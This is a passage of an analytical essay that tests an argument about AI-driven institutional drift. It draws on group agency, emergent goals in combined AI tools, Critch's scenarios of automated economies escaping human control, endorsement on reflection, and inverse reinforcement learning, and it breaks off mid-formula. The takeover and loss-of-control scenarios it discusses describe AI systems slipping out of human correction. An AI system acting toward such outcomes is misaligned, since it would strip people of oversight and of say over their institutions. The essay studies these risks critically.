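Hesham Elrafei, a solicitor and law drafter in the UAE, praises the country's approach to lawmaking for avoiding "endless political debates", according to Legal Cheek's *Making legislative system ‘faster and more precise’* (2025). On this view, debate is mostly a delay, and an AI system that could, without debate, reliably write better laws than a parliament would save everyone time.

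Trivedi and colleagues disagree, partly because people in a free society reasonably hold different values. Any objective ranks some of these values above others, so a system that optimises it settles a disagreement that democracies deliberately leave open. Public procedures let the people affected contribute what they know, contest the result and demand reasons. Without such procedures, Trivedi and colleagues argue, even a correct decision lacks legitimacy, which leads people to accept decisions they dislike. People who don't accept a law may evade or resist it, so it may not achieve the good outcome intended.

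People accept many rules they had no part in making. Central banks set interest rates without asking the public, and few people want to vote on the width of a railway track. Good results alone seem to provide some legitimacy. But elected lawmakers set central banks' goals and can usually change them. It is less clear that people would accept an AI system that also chose the goals.

Existing procedures can also be a poor guide to what people want, as the Los Angeles comments show, and delay can do harm. If a safety rule would save ten lives a year, debating it for two extra years means twenty more deaths. A government could reasonably use AI to shorten the drafting and keep the time for comments. A train driver or a patient may see problems in a draft that an AI tool wrote in 20 minutes, and the comment period is often their first chance to point them out.

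## When a system of institutions can be said to have a goal

Step 6 of the argument is that the resulting system of institutions behaves as if it had a goal. People often talk this way, saying for example that the market wants lower interest rates or that the health system cares only about money. This can be just a figure of speech, but it sometimes helps predict what will happen next.

Saying that a system of institutions has a goal could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that outcomes keep moving in one direction. A stronger claim is that the system resists interference, so that outcomes return to their course after something pushes them off it. The strongest is that attributing a goal to the system predicts its behaviour better than any other explanation that is about as simple. Only the third claim fits the definition of a system-level goal.

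### Five test cases

| System | Do outcomes drift? | Does it resist interference? | Does a goal predict it best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Yes, downhill | It appears to, since water rises behind a dam until it spills over | No, the slope of the ground does better |
| Thermostat | Yes, towards the set temperature | Yes, as far as the heater's power allows | No better than a one-line rule |
| Market | Often, towards a price at which supply meets demand | Often, since new sellers replace those who leave | Only in special conditions |
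| Firm | Often, towards profit | Usually, since owners can replace managers who lose money | Often |
| Legislature | Sometimes | Not much, since an election can reverse its course | Rarely, though a disciplined party may be predictable |

Water follows the slope of the ground, so someone who assumed that rivers aim for the sea would make bad predictions. The Okavango, in southern Africa, ends in an inland delta. Water in a hollow stays there even if a short climb over the rim would let it run to the coast.

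It is harder to say whether a thermostat has a goal. If it is set to 20°C and someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, as we would expect if the thermostat aimed for 20°C. But the rule "switch on below 20°C" predicts the same thing. The two explanations make different predictions only if someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. A device that aimed for 20°C would stop switching on the air conditioner in a cold room, whereas an ordinary thermostat would keep making the room colder.

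Someone who knows that an airline aims to make a profit can guess that it will raise fares before a holiday and drop a route when fuel gets expensive, without knowing who makes those decisions or what software they use.

### Groups as agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have an influential account of how a group can be an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that an agent must have something like beliefs about how things are, something like goals for how they should be, and the ability to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A hospital could meet all three conditions, because its records can serve as beliefs and its targets as goals, and its staff can use the records to pursue the targets.

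List argues that if we can't explain what a group does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists treat firms this way, and List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may match the textbook picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. Courts, universities and states can also qualify, even if their members disagree about what the group should do. Pedestrians on a street do not qualify, because treating them as one agent explains nothing extra. Workers on strike do not qualify either, since each worker's own reasons explain why they take part.

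By this standard, a hospital and a court are each an agent, but together they probably aren't one, because they share no records, targets or staff. If they form a system with a goal, it must be in a looser sense than List's.

A group can also reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, even if it relies only on their votes. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant has to pay for an injury. The defendant is liable only if their negligence caused the harm and they had a duty of care towards the injured person.

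| | Did negligence cause the harm? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote separately on causation and duty and derive liability from the results. None of the judges has reasoned badly. The outcomes differ because the majority that finds causation and the majority that finds a duty are different pairs of judges, with only Judge C in both.

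In another of Pettit's examples, a group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects. Three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the plan. But each condition has the support of two workers, so if they voted on each condition separately, they would approve the plan.

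Pettit concludes that groups must either follow their members' views on every question and risk contradicting themselves, or keep the group's views consistent and sometimes overrule the members. Groups that last cannot avoid this choice for long, because their past decisions have implications for new ones. Pettit argues that many groups choose consistency, and that this gives them minds of their own without any mysterious collective consciousness.

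A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) cites a proof by List and Pettit that the judges' dilemma is a case of a more general impossibility. Roughly, a voting rule will sometimes produce contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts all voters equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. The dilemma also occurs in practice, and *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines examples from the US Supreme Court.

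Some philosophers reply that the votes and the voting rule still determine what the group decides, so there is no need to suppose that it has a mind. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups exist at all. Step 6 doesn't depend on settling these questions, only on the fact that a group's decision can differ from what its members want, depending on how it combines their views.

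Software often combines advisers' views by counting the answers to each question separately, which can produce a recommendation that most of the advisers oppose. Suppose a city asks three advisers, human or AI, whether demand for a clinic is low and whether its patients could easily travel to another one, but doesn't ask whether the clinic should close. Its software recommends closure if each question gets a majority of yeses. If one adviser answers yes to both questions, another only to the first, and the third only to the second, the software recommends closure. Yet two of the three advisers would keep the clinic open, because each of them answered no to one of the questions.

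### Dennett's criterion

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to test whether something is an intentional system without looking inside it. The "intentional stance" means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals. Dennett, quoted by List, counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system.

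The solar system and a volcano fail this test, because physics predicts them much better than goals would. A chess program passes, because an opponent who has never seen its code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen. Treating a thermostat as having a goal is useful but yields few predictions, since it predicts only when the thermostat will switch on.

The criterion can also apply to groups without a leader. The goal of building a mound may predict much of what a termite colony does, including its repairs after damage, though it would be strange to say that a single termite plans the mound. Or suppose one program on a social network removes unpopular posts and another promotes posts that hold people's attention. If together they steadily pushed users towards one political view, the goal of spreading that view might predict well what the pair would do next, even though neither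 program has a political objective.

Dennett's test needs a standard of comparison. Attributing a goal to a system may look useful only because nobody has tried an alternative, and predictions that work under normal conditions may fail when conditions change. Researchers have tried to make the test more precise, in some cases by measuring how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's choices.

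### When one agent is a faithful summary of many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply a test like Dennett's to groups. They worry that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a collective agent with abilities and goals that none of the systems has.

One method compares two models of the same group. In the detailed model, every participant makes its own choices, while in the simple model, one agent chooses for the whole group. For example, to predict how 1,000 citizens would respond to a tax, a researcher could work out each citizen's response and add up the results, or work out how the tax changes a single imaginary agent's incentives and predict what that agent would do. The simple model is a faithful summary if both models give the same answer for every change that the simple model covers. In that case, treating the group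 as one agent gives correct results.

A system doesn't necessarily have a goal just because its past behaviour fits one. A correctly wired thermostat behaves exactly like a device that aims for 20°C until someone changes the wiring.

The method explains how an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, acts as a whole to get as much reward as possible even though neither of its two parts has the reward itself as its objective. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring. The actor's objective is to pick an action for which the critic predicts high reward.

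A clinic could create the same arrangement by accident. Suppose one tool forecasts how much insurers will pay for each kind of appointment, and another fills the diary with whichever kind has the highest forecast. Scans bring in $300 and consultations $200, so the diary fills with scans. If insurers cut the payment for scans to $150, the forecasts change and the diary fills with consultations instead. Together the tools maximise the clinic's income, although the first optimises only the accuracy of its forecasts and the second only the forecast payment.

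Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, when the system makes a single decision, the actor and critic can be faithfully summarised as one agent that maximises reward. This matters for safety because a standard method of analysing incentives suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence the state of the world, while the combined system does. Similarly, an auditor who examined the clinic's tools separately might find nothing that favoured profitable patients, even if the tools together did.

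Participants can share a goal without forming a single agent. The paper gives an example, adapted here to hospitals. Two hospitals share a benefit of 2 if both install a new records system, 1 if both keep the old one, and 0 if their systems differ. A single agent in charge of both would install the new system. Separately run hospitals could get stuck with the old one, because neither can improve the result by switching alone. They would act like one agent if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice.

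### A simulation of five countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated world of five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but the world's total pollution harms them. The researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or an advertising campaign might, and recorded how the votes changed.

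They then tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how shifts in the citizens' preferences changed the country's preferences. The table compares its errors on 500 new examples with the errors from assuming that pollution stays the same.

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error when assuming no change | Difference |
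|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which picks the level with the greatest total benefit to citizens | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator, in which one randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The 95.0% reduction is less impressive than it looks because, under that rule, the citizens' preferences add up to a national preference of exactly the form that the researchers assumed. The single-agent model was therefore certain to be correct if the network learned it well. The median-vote result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

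The comparison is also a weak test, since any reasonable forecast should beat the assumption that nothing changes. To show that a goal is the best predictor, the researchers would have to compare their goal-based forecast with one that uses the same data but doesn't treat countries as agents. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism.

The random dictator result shows that a group can consist entirely of rational people and still not be usefully described as one agent. This is partly due to chance, though, because if a different person decides each time, it is hard for any model to predict the result without knowing who that person is.

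### A goal that none of the countries has

The simulation treats each country as an agent, but step 6 is about the whole system. A simplified version of the same model, with invented numbers, shows how a whole system could have a goal of its own. Suppose each of five identical countries gains 12q − q² from its own pollution q and loses 0.2Q² from the world total Q.

If each country does what is best for itself, given what the others do, it chooses a pollution level of 3. Total pollution is then 15, and each country's welfare is −18. If the countries could make a binding agreement, each would choose a level of 1 and have a welfare of 6. The world is therefore not acting as if its goal were to maximise the countries' total welfare.

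But the five countries together do act exactly like a planner with a different goal. A planner who counted all five countries' gains, but counted the harm as if only one country suffered it, would also choose 3 for each country. If a tax reduced the 12 in the formula to 8, the planner and the five separate countries would all choose 2. The planner's goal therefore predicts the joint result before and after the tax.

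None of the five countries has this goal. It arises because each one ignores the harm it does to the other four. We can predict the same result by assuming only that each country looks after itself, so the planner is a convenient summary and not a hidden cause. The mathematics is unusually tidy here, and many systems can't be summarised this way. Still, the example shows that step 6 is coherent, because individually rational choices can add up to the pursuit of something that no participant wants.

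### Processes that outlast their participants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch focuses more on a process's resistance to disruption than on its goals. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

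Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains it in a comment under the name tkgilbert. In such cases, people's roles and the structure of the market explain more than the identity of any particular firm.

Critch illustrates this with several versions of a story about companies that automate themselves. Software replaces managers before engineers in one version, and engineers first in another. In one, the companies abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, and in another the banks automate to keep up. All the versions end with an economy that people no longer control and eventually can't survive in. Competition works rather like a thermostat, because whichever companies are slower lose business to faster ones until the economy has sped up again.

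If competition drives the process, making one company's AI safer may change little, because a less careful company can take over its role. Critch suggests that changing the whole group's direction may sometimes be easier than holding back one member, just as persuading all the walkers to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one of them to leave. Critch wants work on both individual systems and the pressures between them.

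Not all such processes are bad. Critch supports a proposal for companies to compete to regulate AI well, and recommends learning from organisations that stay reliable even as their staff change.

The stories are not evidence that real economies resist correction, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. They also leave a gap, because if each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, the shareholders could presumably spend the profits on things that people value. Critch's ending requires competition to favour companies that reinvest nearly everything over those that pay out enough to keep people alive and well. That may happen, but the cost of supporting people could also be too small to decide which companies win.

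Researchers could look for resistance in existing systems by finding cases where the participants changed. For example, hospitals buy billing software from different suppliers. If the share of patients coded as complex rises by a similar amount whichever supplier a hospital uses, and keeps rising after the hospital changes supplier, the payment system explains the rise better than any one product does.

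### Does every system have some goal?

An obvious objection to step 6 is that any behaviour fits some goal. For example, a river's goal could be to flow exactly where it flows. Jørgensen and colleagues accept a version of this point. If an agent values every outcome equally, every action is rational for it, so anything can count as that kind of agent. Describing something this way never leads to a false prediction because the description is consistent with any behaviour and so predicts nothing.

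They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of choosing changes in at least some circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never adjust how they choose can't form a non-trivial agent. A thermostat follows one fixed rule however the heating is wired, so it doesn't qualify, and neither would a thousand unconnected thermostats. Institutions differ because they retrain their tools and replace those that cost too much.

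A system must change to count as having a goal, but change isn't enough, because people can still invent a goal to fit whatever has happened. A better safeguard is to state the goal in advance and see whether it predicts the effects of a new policy. In the simple adoption dilemma, a hospital and an insurer both buy AI tools, but a charge of more than 2 on each tool would make them both stop. The goal of buying as many tools as possible fits the original purchases but wouldn't predict this change, whereas the goal of each side protecting its own income would.

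The claim in step 6 is that a goal can be used to predict what a market's participants do together, as it was for the five countries. Another objection is that markets have no aims, because they are only places where people with aims meet. This is true if having an aim requires an intention, but the claim in step 6 doesn't require one.

This claim faces a more serious difficulty. Economists proved in the 1970s that even if every consumer is perfectly rational, their combined demand need not resemble that of any single rational consumer. A market may therefore lack a goal even in the predictive sense, so researchers have to show for each market that it has one rather than assume so because its participants do.

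### If outcomes only drift

For most of the systems in this argument, it is hard to show that assigning the whole system a single goal helps predict its behaviour. Hospitals and insurers, for instance, work against each other over payment. Treating them as two agents with opposed goals explains why insurers pay less for some claims after hospitals start coding more patients as complex, which a single goal such as "raise medical spending" would not explain.

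Most of the worry remains even if the system as a whole has no goal. If medical spending keeps rising without making patients healthier, they and their employers pay for it whether or not the system resists change. Since there would be no goal to endorse, step 7 would have to be about whether people endorse the direction of the drift. The harm could also continue for a long time if step 5 is right and people have become worse at noticing and correcting it.

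But if a system is only drifting, its future is less certain and the problem is easier to fix. A trend that nothing maintains may stop by itself, and correcting a few tools may be enough. Changing the objective of the cost-based risk score removed most of its bias against Black patients, and nothing in that evidence suggests that the system resisted the change. If hospital coding instead returned to its old path each time someone corrected a tool, regulators would have to change how insurers pay hospitals.

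## When a goal is one that no one endorses on reflection

Step 7 of the argument is that no one endorses the system's goal on reflection. People can choose a tool without endorsing what it is for, so the fact that many people use AI tools by choice does not refute this step.

Suppose a patient with back pain wants help today. The clinic offers an AI chat now or a doctor in three weeks, so the patient chooses the chat, and afterwards approves of it because it was quick and polite. Then the patient learns that the clinic's software steers people towards whichever treatment pays best. If learning this would make the patient withdraw their approval, then they wanted, chose and approved of the service without endorsing its goal on reflection.

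People's choices are weak evidence of what they endorse, partly because choices depend on the options available. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that choices also mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. For example, someone who puts work before friends makes the same choices whether out of ambition or fear of the boss.

### Three accounts of endorsement

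In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about one's own desires. He imagined two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants to stop, and wants to act on the desire to stop. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring which desire he acts on, though he may reason well about how to get it. On this account, people endorse a motive when they want it to be the one they act on. An optimiser resembles the wanton because it can search cleverly for ways to reach a goal without ever assessing the goal itself.

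People who regret or resist their own motives would be evidence of non-endorsement, such as an official who meets a processing target every week but wishes they cared less about it. But the account concerns what people want now, not what they would want if they knew more, so a doctor who sincerely wants to follow a risk score, unaware that it predicts cost instead of illness, would count as endorsing it. The philosopher Gary Watson also objected that a desire doesn't gain special authority just by being about another desire.

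In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) starts from people's "considered judgments", which they make calmly, with confidence and with nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that would explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. In the wide version of the method, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

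For example, a hospital manager might believe that equally ill patients deserve equal access to extra care, and also trust the cost-based risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. After learning that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify, the manager can't keep both views. On this account, the evidence that people don't endorse a goal is that they reject it once they have heard the arguments and settled on their principles. The score's manufacturer helped design a better objective after seeing the results, which suggests that even the manufacturer didn't endorse the old objective's effects.

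Rawls doubts that anyone can consider every relevant argument, and leaves open whether an equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether people's starting points affect where they end up. Two thoughtful people might therefore reach opposite views of the same system. Rawls also allows us to discard hesitant judgments, which could exclude much of what people think about unfamiliar AI tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a reasonable reply, that people may well give up their hesitant judgments during reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude them at the start.

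Ideal-adviser theories appeal to a better-informed version of the same person. In Peter Railton's account, what is good for you is what you would want your actual self to want if you had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Nobody can consult such an adviser, so the nearest evidence is probably the advice of people who have seen a tool's records, or who have lived both with it and without it.

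Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised what are now standard objections to these theories. A fully informed adviser would have to know what many different lives feel like from the inside, but living one life can make a person unable to appreciate another. If the adviser forgot each life before trying the next, they could not compare them. Sobel added that a fully informed adviser might regard our ordinary, limited lives much as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and so advise us badly. Edelman and colleagues ask what counts as "full information". A resident judging a road plan might need only the traffic forecasts, or might also need to know what it is like to lose the street they grew up on. Deciding which information the resident needs already requires a view about what matters.

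These objections weaken step 7 less than they weaken a theory of the good life. To judge a system of institutions, people mainly need to know what it increases, who gains and loses, and what the realistic alternatives are.

### Who counts as "no one"?

If "no one" means not a single person, one billionaire who is happy with the goal is enough to refute step 7. If it means that no majority endorses the goal, step 7 is too easy to satisfy, because governments often pursue goals that most voters would not have chosen. If it means that no one would endorse the goal once informed, step 7 rightly excludes approval that depends on ignorance, but one well-informed supporter would still refute it.

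A more useful claim is that hardly anyone would choose the system's goal after learning what it does and how it compares with the alternatives. This claim is weaker than step 7 as worded, but would still be alarming if true.

A majority vote for every part of a system doesn't show that anyone wants the whole. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination in a set of votes can be the one with the fewest supporters. In the simplest example, three people vote on three proposals. One votes yes-yes-no, another yes-no-yes and the third no-yes-yes. Each proposal passes two to one, so the result is yes-yes-yes, a combination nobody voted for. Unlike the questions before Pettit's three judges, the proposals need not be logically connected.

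Brams and colleagues found a real case among about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990. No voter had chosen the winning side on all 28 propositions, which is unsurprising because there were about 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The results for three related propositions on environmental bonds are more informative. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

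The result can even be the exact opposite of the most popular combination. Suppose 11 people vote on four proposals. Three reject all four, and the other eight each accept three and reject one, with two of those eight rejecting each proposal. Every proposal passes by six votes to five, yet nobody voted for all four, and rejecting all four was the most popular combination. In *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, Scarsini (1998) proved that all the combinations close to the winner can also lack supporters.

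### Five tools that nobody wanted together

Separate decisions about AI tools could have the same form. In this invented example, five residents vote on a tool for each of the five domains.

| Resident | Hospital | Court | Fund | Planning office | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
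| E | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Result** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** |

All five tools pass, though every resident wanted only three. The residents may still accept this result because, as Brams and colleagues warn, a combination can be nobody's first choice without most people preferring any particular alternative to it. Suppose each tool is worth 1 to a resident who supports it. If it is worth −1 to a resident who opposes it, everyone gains 3 − 2 = 1 overall and should be fairly content. If it is worth −2, everyone ends up with 3 − 4 = −1, and all five would rather have no tools, even though a majority voted for each one.

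People may also approve of each tool on its own and still reject the set. Suppose each tool alone is worth 3 to each person, but each pair of tools subtracts 2, perhaps because errors spread from one office's records to another's. Two tools are then worth 6 − 2 = 4. Five tools form ten pairs, so they are worth 15 − 20 = −5. Rawls similarly notes that a social system may be unjust even if none of its institutions is unjust taken separately.

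Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote for as many whole packages as they find acceptable. Five tools would give 32 packages, which is just about manageable. The greater obstacle is that hospital boards, courts and funds decide separately and in different years, so no one holds such a vote. Surveying people about one tool at a time would also miss the problem.

### When the tools shape the values

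The hardest problem for step 7 is that tools may change the values people use to judge them. People could then sincerely endorse the system's goal, which would make step 7 false even though the system had gone badly wrong.

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, describes one way people can end up with goals they don't endorse on reflection. Their preferences can adjust, without their intending it, to what they can get, as in the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished these adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately learning to want what is possible. One test for an adaptive preference is to offer the missing option and see whether the preference changes.

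The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them that they could expect better, and then they began to demand it. Similarly, people who have never had a judge read their whole file may not miss it.

Nussbaum proposes judging societies partly by whether people can be healthy, take part in politics and do other central things, whatever they say they want. An outsider could then dismiss any contentment they find inconvenient as adaptation. Nussbaum accepts that some adaptation is healthy, as when a child gives up wishing to fly like a bird. To call patients' satisfaction with an AI service adaptive, researchers would therefore need evidence that it arose because the alternative had disappeared. They could give some patients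 several months with a doctor who has plenty of time, then ask whether they would go back to the AI service.

Values can also change without anyone losing an option. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes friends on holiday who skipped the opera because it wouldn't add to their Fitbit step counts. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-forming values meets a simplified version of them and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says an institution or a technology can supply the simplified version.

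Groups can be captured too. The United Nations publishes an index that ranks countries by quality of life. According to research that Nguyen cites, the committee behind it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments became intensely concerned with their positions, even though no concrete reward depended on them.

People can use a proxy without being captured, as long as they check it against their fuller values and are willing to drop it. Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of capture, which would look different in a survey. In wholesale capture, people describe their values differently, while in application capture they describe them as before but use the proxy to apply them. For example, a planner might still say that good neighbourhoods are places where people know each other, yet judge every layout by its score for access to services. Comparing the planner's words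 with the planner's decisions would reveal the gap, but after wholesale capture there would be no such gap.

Nguyen's explanation of the harm provides another kind of evidence. People normally try out a value, notice whether living by it engages or bores them, and adjust it. An institution designs its measure to be easy to count and compare, and people who adopt the measure unchanged stop making those adjustments. If teachers who fully accept a test-score target find their work increasingly empty, that counts against the target even if they say they approve of it. Their consent doesn't remove the harm, and Nguyen compares it to accepting a phone's licence agreement, where the user technically agrees but has no say over the details. But Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since a simple measure can be efficient and motivating.

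Reflection alone may not undo capture, because reflective equilibrium begins with the judgments people already have. Some philosophers give those first judgments some priority, which could preserve captured ones. Others allow people to abandon their first judgments entirely, as in a moral conversion. This could free people from capture, but it could also make capture worse if the tool being judged supplies the arguments. Independent sources of argument and a record of what people valued before they adopted the tool would help.

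### Values lost on the way up

Institutions can also lack information about people's values and so pursue goals that no one endorses. In Edelman and colleagues' main example, someone joins a social network for meaningful connection. The network's software records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. The revenue figure doesn't distinguish an hour with an old friend from an hour of compulsive scrolling. In education, debate about test scores can crowd out the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens before anyone has argued against that wish.

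Edelman and colleagues call their remedy full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. They argue that a ranking of preferences leaves out people's reasons, while values written as plain text, such as "be helpful", are too open to interpretation. They prefer "thick" models of value, which distinguish values from passing wants and record how values support each other. An assistant using such a model might find that a person who asks for help with their health cares more about having the energy to enjoy physical activity than about getting good blood-test results.

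The paper's main case study is a method in which an LLM interviews people about what they would pay attention to when deciding a hard question, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge whether one of the resulting values would be wiser to follow than another in that situation, and the method combines their judgments. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

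People can find a procedure fair without endorsing its result, and the method may be less neutral than it seems. Edelman and colleagues say that a thick model fixes the form of values and not their content, much as grammar doesn't dictate what people say. But some participants began by opposing abortion because of the Bible, and the interviews drew out values such as consulting trusted mentors. A devout participant could reply that obeying scripture was the value and that the method had filtered it out. An LLM interviewer could also shape the values it records. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question, and they acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

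Better information also doesn't guarantee better incentives. A social network could know exactly what its users value and still earn more from keeping them scrolling. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI intermediaries could negotiate for large groups of customers and pay companies according to how much those customers' lives improve. This might help, but it is less convincing than their account of how values get lost, because the measure of improvement would become a target that companies could meet without improving customers' lives.

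### Do shareholders endorse the outcome?

One objection to step 7 is that somebody always endorses the outcome, usually whoever profits. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn of AI-run companies that ruthlessly maximise returns to shareholders, but the shareholders would surely approve.

Shareholders may approve of their own company's profits without approving of what all the companies do together. In the simple adoption table for hospitals and insurers, an investor who owned both sides would lose 2 when both bought tools. But the company that sold the tools would gain, so its owners might be pleased.

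Rawls's method would set aside both their approval and the complaints of the hospital's owners, because people who stand to gain or lose are poor judges. A fairer question for both groups is whether they would favour the arrangement if they didn't know which company they owned. Many might say no, especially since they are also patients and pay insurance premiums.

Some people might understand the whole system, consider the alternatives and still sincerely think that maximising returns is the best goal for a society. They would endorse the goal on reflection, so step 7 as worded would be false. The problem would then be a few people getting what they want at the expense of many others. That is a familiar political conflict, and it may be no less harmful than pursuing a goal that no one endorses. The majority might still be able to change the system if correction, the subject of step 5, still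 worked.

### Were institutions any better before AI?

Another objection is that institutions have never pursued what people would endorse on reflection. The women Nussbaum described lived under institutions that did not use AI, and in 1972 New York used a disputed proxy to choose which fire companies to close. Nguyen describes how US law schools used to pursue different missions, such as social activism or academic research. After a magazine began to rank them, most gave up those missions to improve their rank, and many students came to treat a high rank as the goal itself.

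This objection is largely right about the past. It also shows that researchers can't conclude that AI has made things worse just because no one endorses a goal today. They would have to compare similar institutions with and without the tools, and ask informed people which they would rather live under. Some would choose the institutions that use AI. For example, a defendant might prefer a consistent tool to a prejudiced judge.

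But bad goals aren't acceptable just because they have a long history, and AI could make them harder to escape. Edelman and colleagues share Kulveit and colleagues' worry that institutions will care less about people once they no longer need them. Human staff could also bend a bad rule. A benefits clerk who saw that a form had no box for a family's real problem could telephone a colleague, whereas a tool that scores the form uses only what is in the boxes. Clerks could also be lazy or cruel, and some used their discretion to turn away people they disliked. Whether replacing human staff moves institutions closer to what people would endorse therefore depends on whether staff more often used their discretion well or badly, which may well differ between a benefits office and a court.

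## Inferring what a system is optimising for from its decisions

Steps 6 and 7 of the argument concern a goal that nobody has written down, so researchers can test them only by inferring the goal from institutions' decisions. They already do this for single AI systems, tax codes and legislatures, and the same methods could in principle work for many institutions at once.

### Why behaviour never fixes a single goal

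Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs reinforcement learning backwards. Researchers observe a system's behaviour and look for a reward, or score, that would explain it.

Researchers who try to infer a system's reward from its decisions always find more than one that fits. Amin and Singh (2016) give three reasons in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that never varies fits any behaviour. Doubling a reward, or adding 10 to it everywhere, doesn't change which behaviour is best. And two quite different rewards can favour the same behaviour in the conditions that researchers observed. For example, if heart patients are both sicker and more profitable than people with back pain, a hospital that treats them first may be prioritising either sickness or profit.

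Only the last of these matters much in practice, and Amin and Singh show that researchers can sometimes remove it by observing the same agent in a few different environments. If insurers began to pay more for back surgery than for heart care, the hospital's response would help to separate the two explanations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a similar result for one class of problems. Researchers can recover a reward, up to a constant, by observing two agents that share it, if the agents face suitably different conditions or differ in how much weight they give to future rewards.

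A decision-maker's goal is harder to infer when it makes mistakes. A court that releases many people who go on to reoffend may care little about reoffending, or it may care a lot and be bad at predicting it. If researchers know nothing about how well a decision-maker pursues its goal, any reward can fit its behaviour, according to a result quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Researchers therefore have to assume a model of how goals lead to behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. They also warn that no simple model fully captures how people's preferences relate to what they do.

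One remedy is to measure ability separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to test what a system can do in controlled conditions, then check whether it uses that ability. Researchers could give a court's software old cases with known outcomes. If it predicted reoffending well but the court kept releasing people the software marked as dangerous, poor prediction would be a less likely explanation for those releases.

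### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses a slightly different question from IRL. It starts with a possible goal and measures how much better than chance that goal predicts a system's decisions. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a more precise version of Dennett's test of whether a goal is useful for prediction.

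The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. An agent pursuing U need not be perfect, so the model lets its competence vary. It gives option d the probability

p(d) = e^(βU(d)) / (the sum of e^(βU) over all the options)

When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β rises, it chooses the better option more reliably. For a given level of success, this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision with n options, the score is

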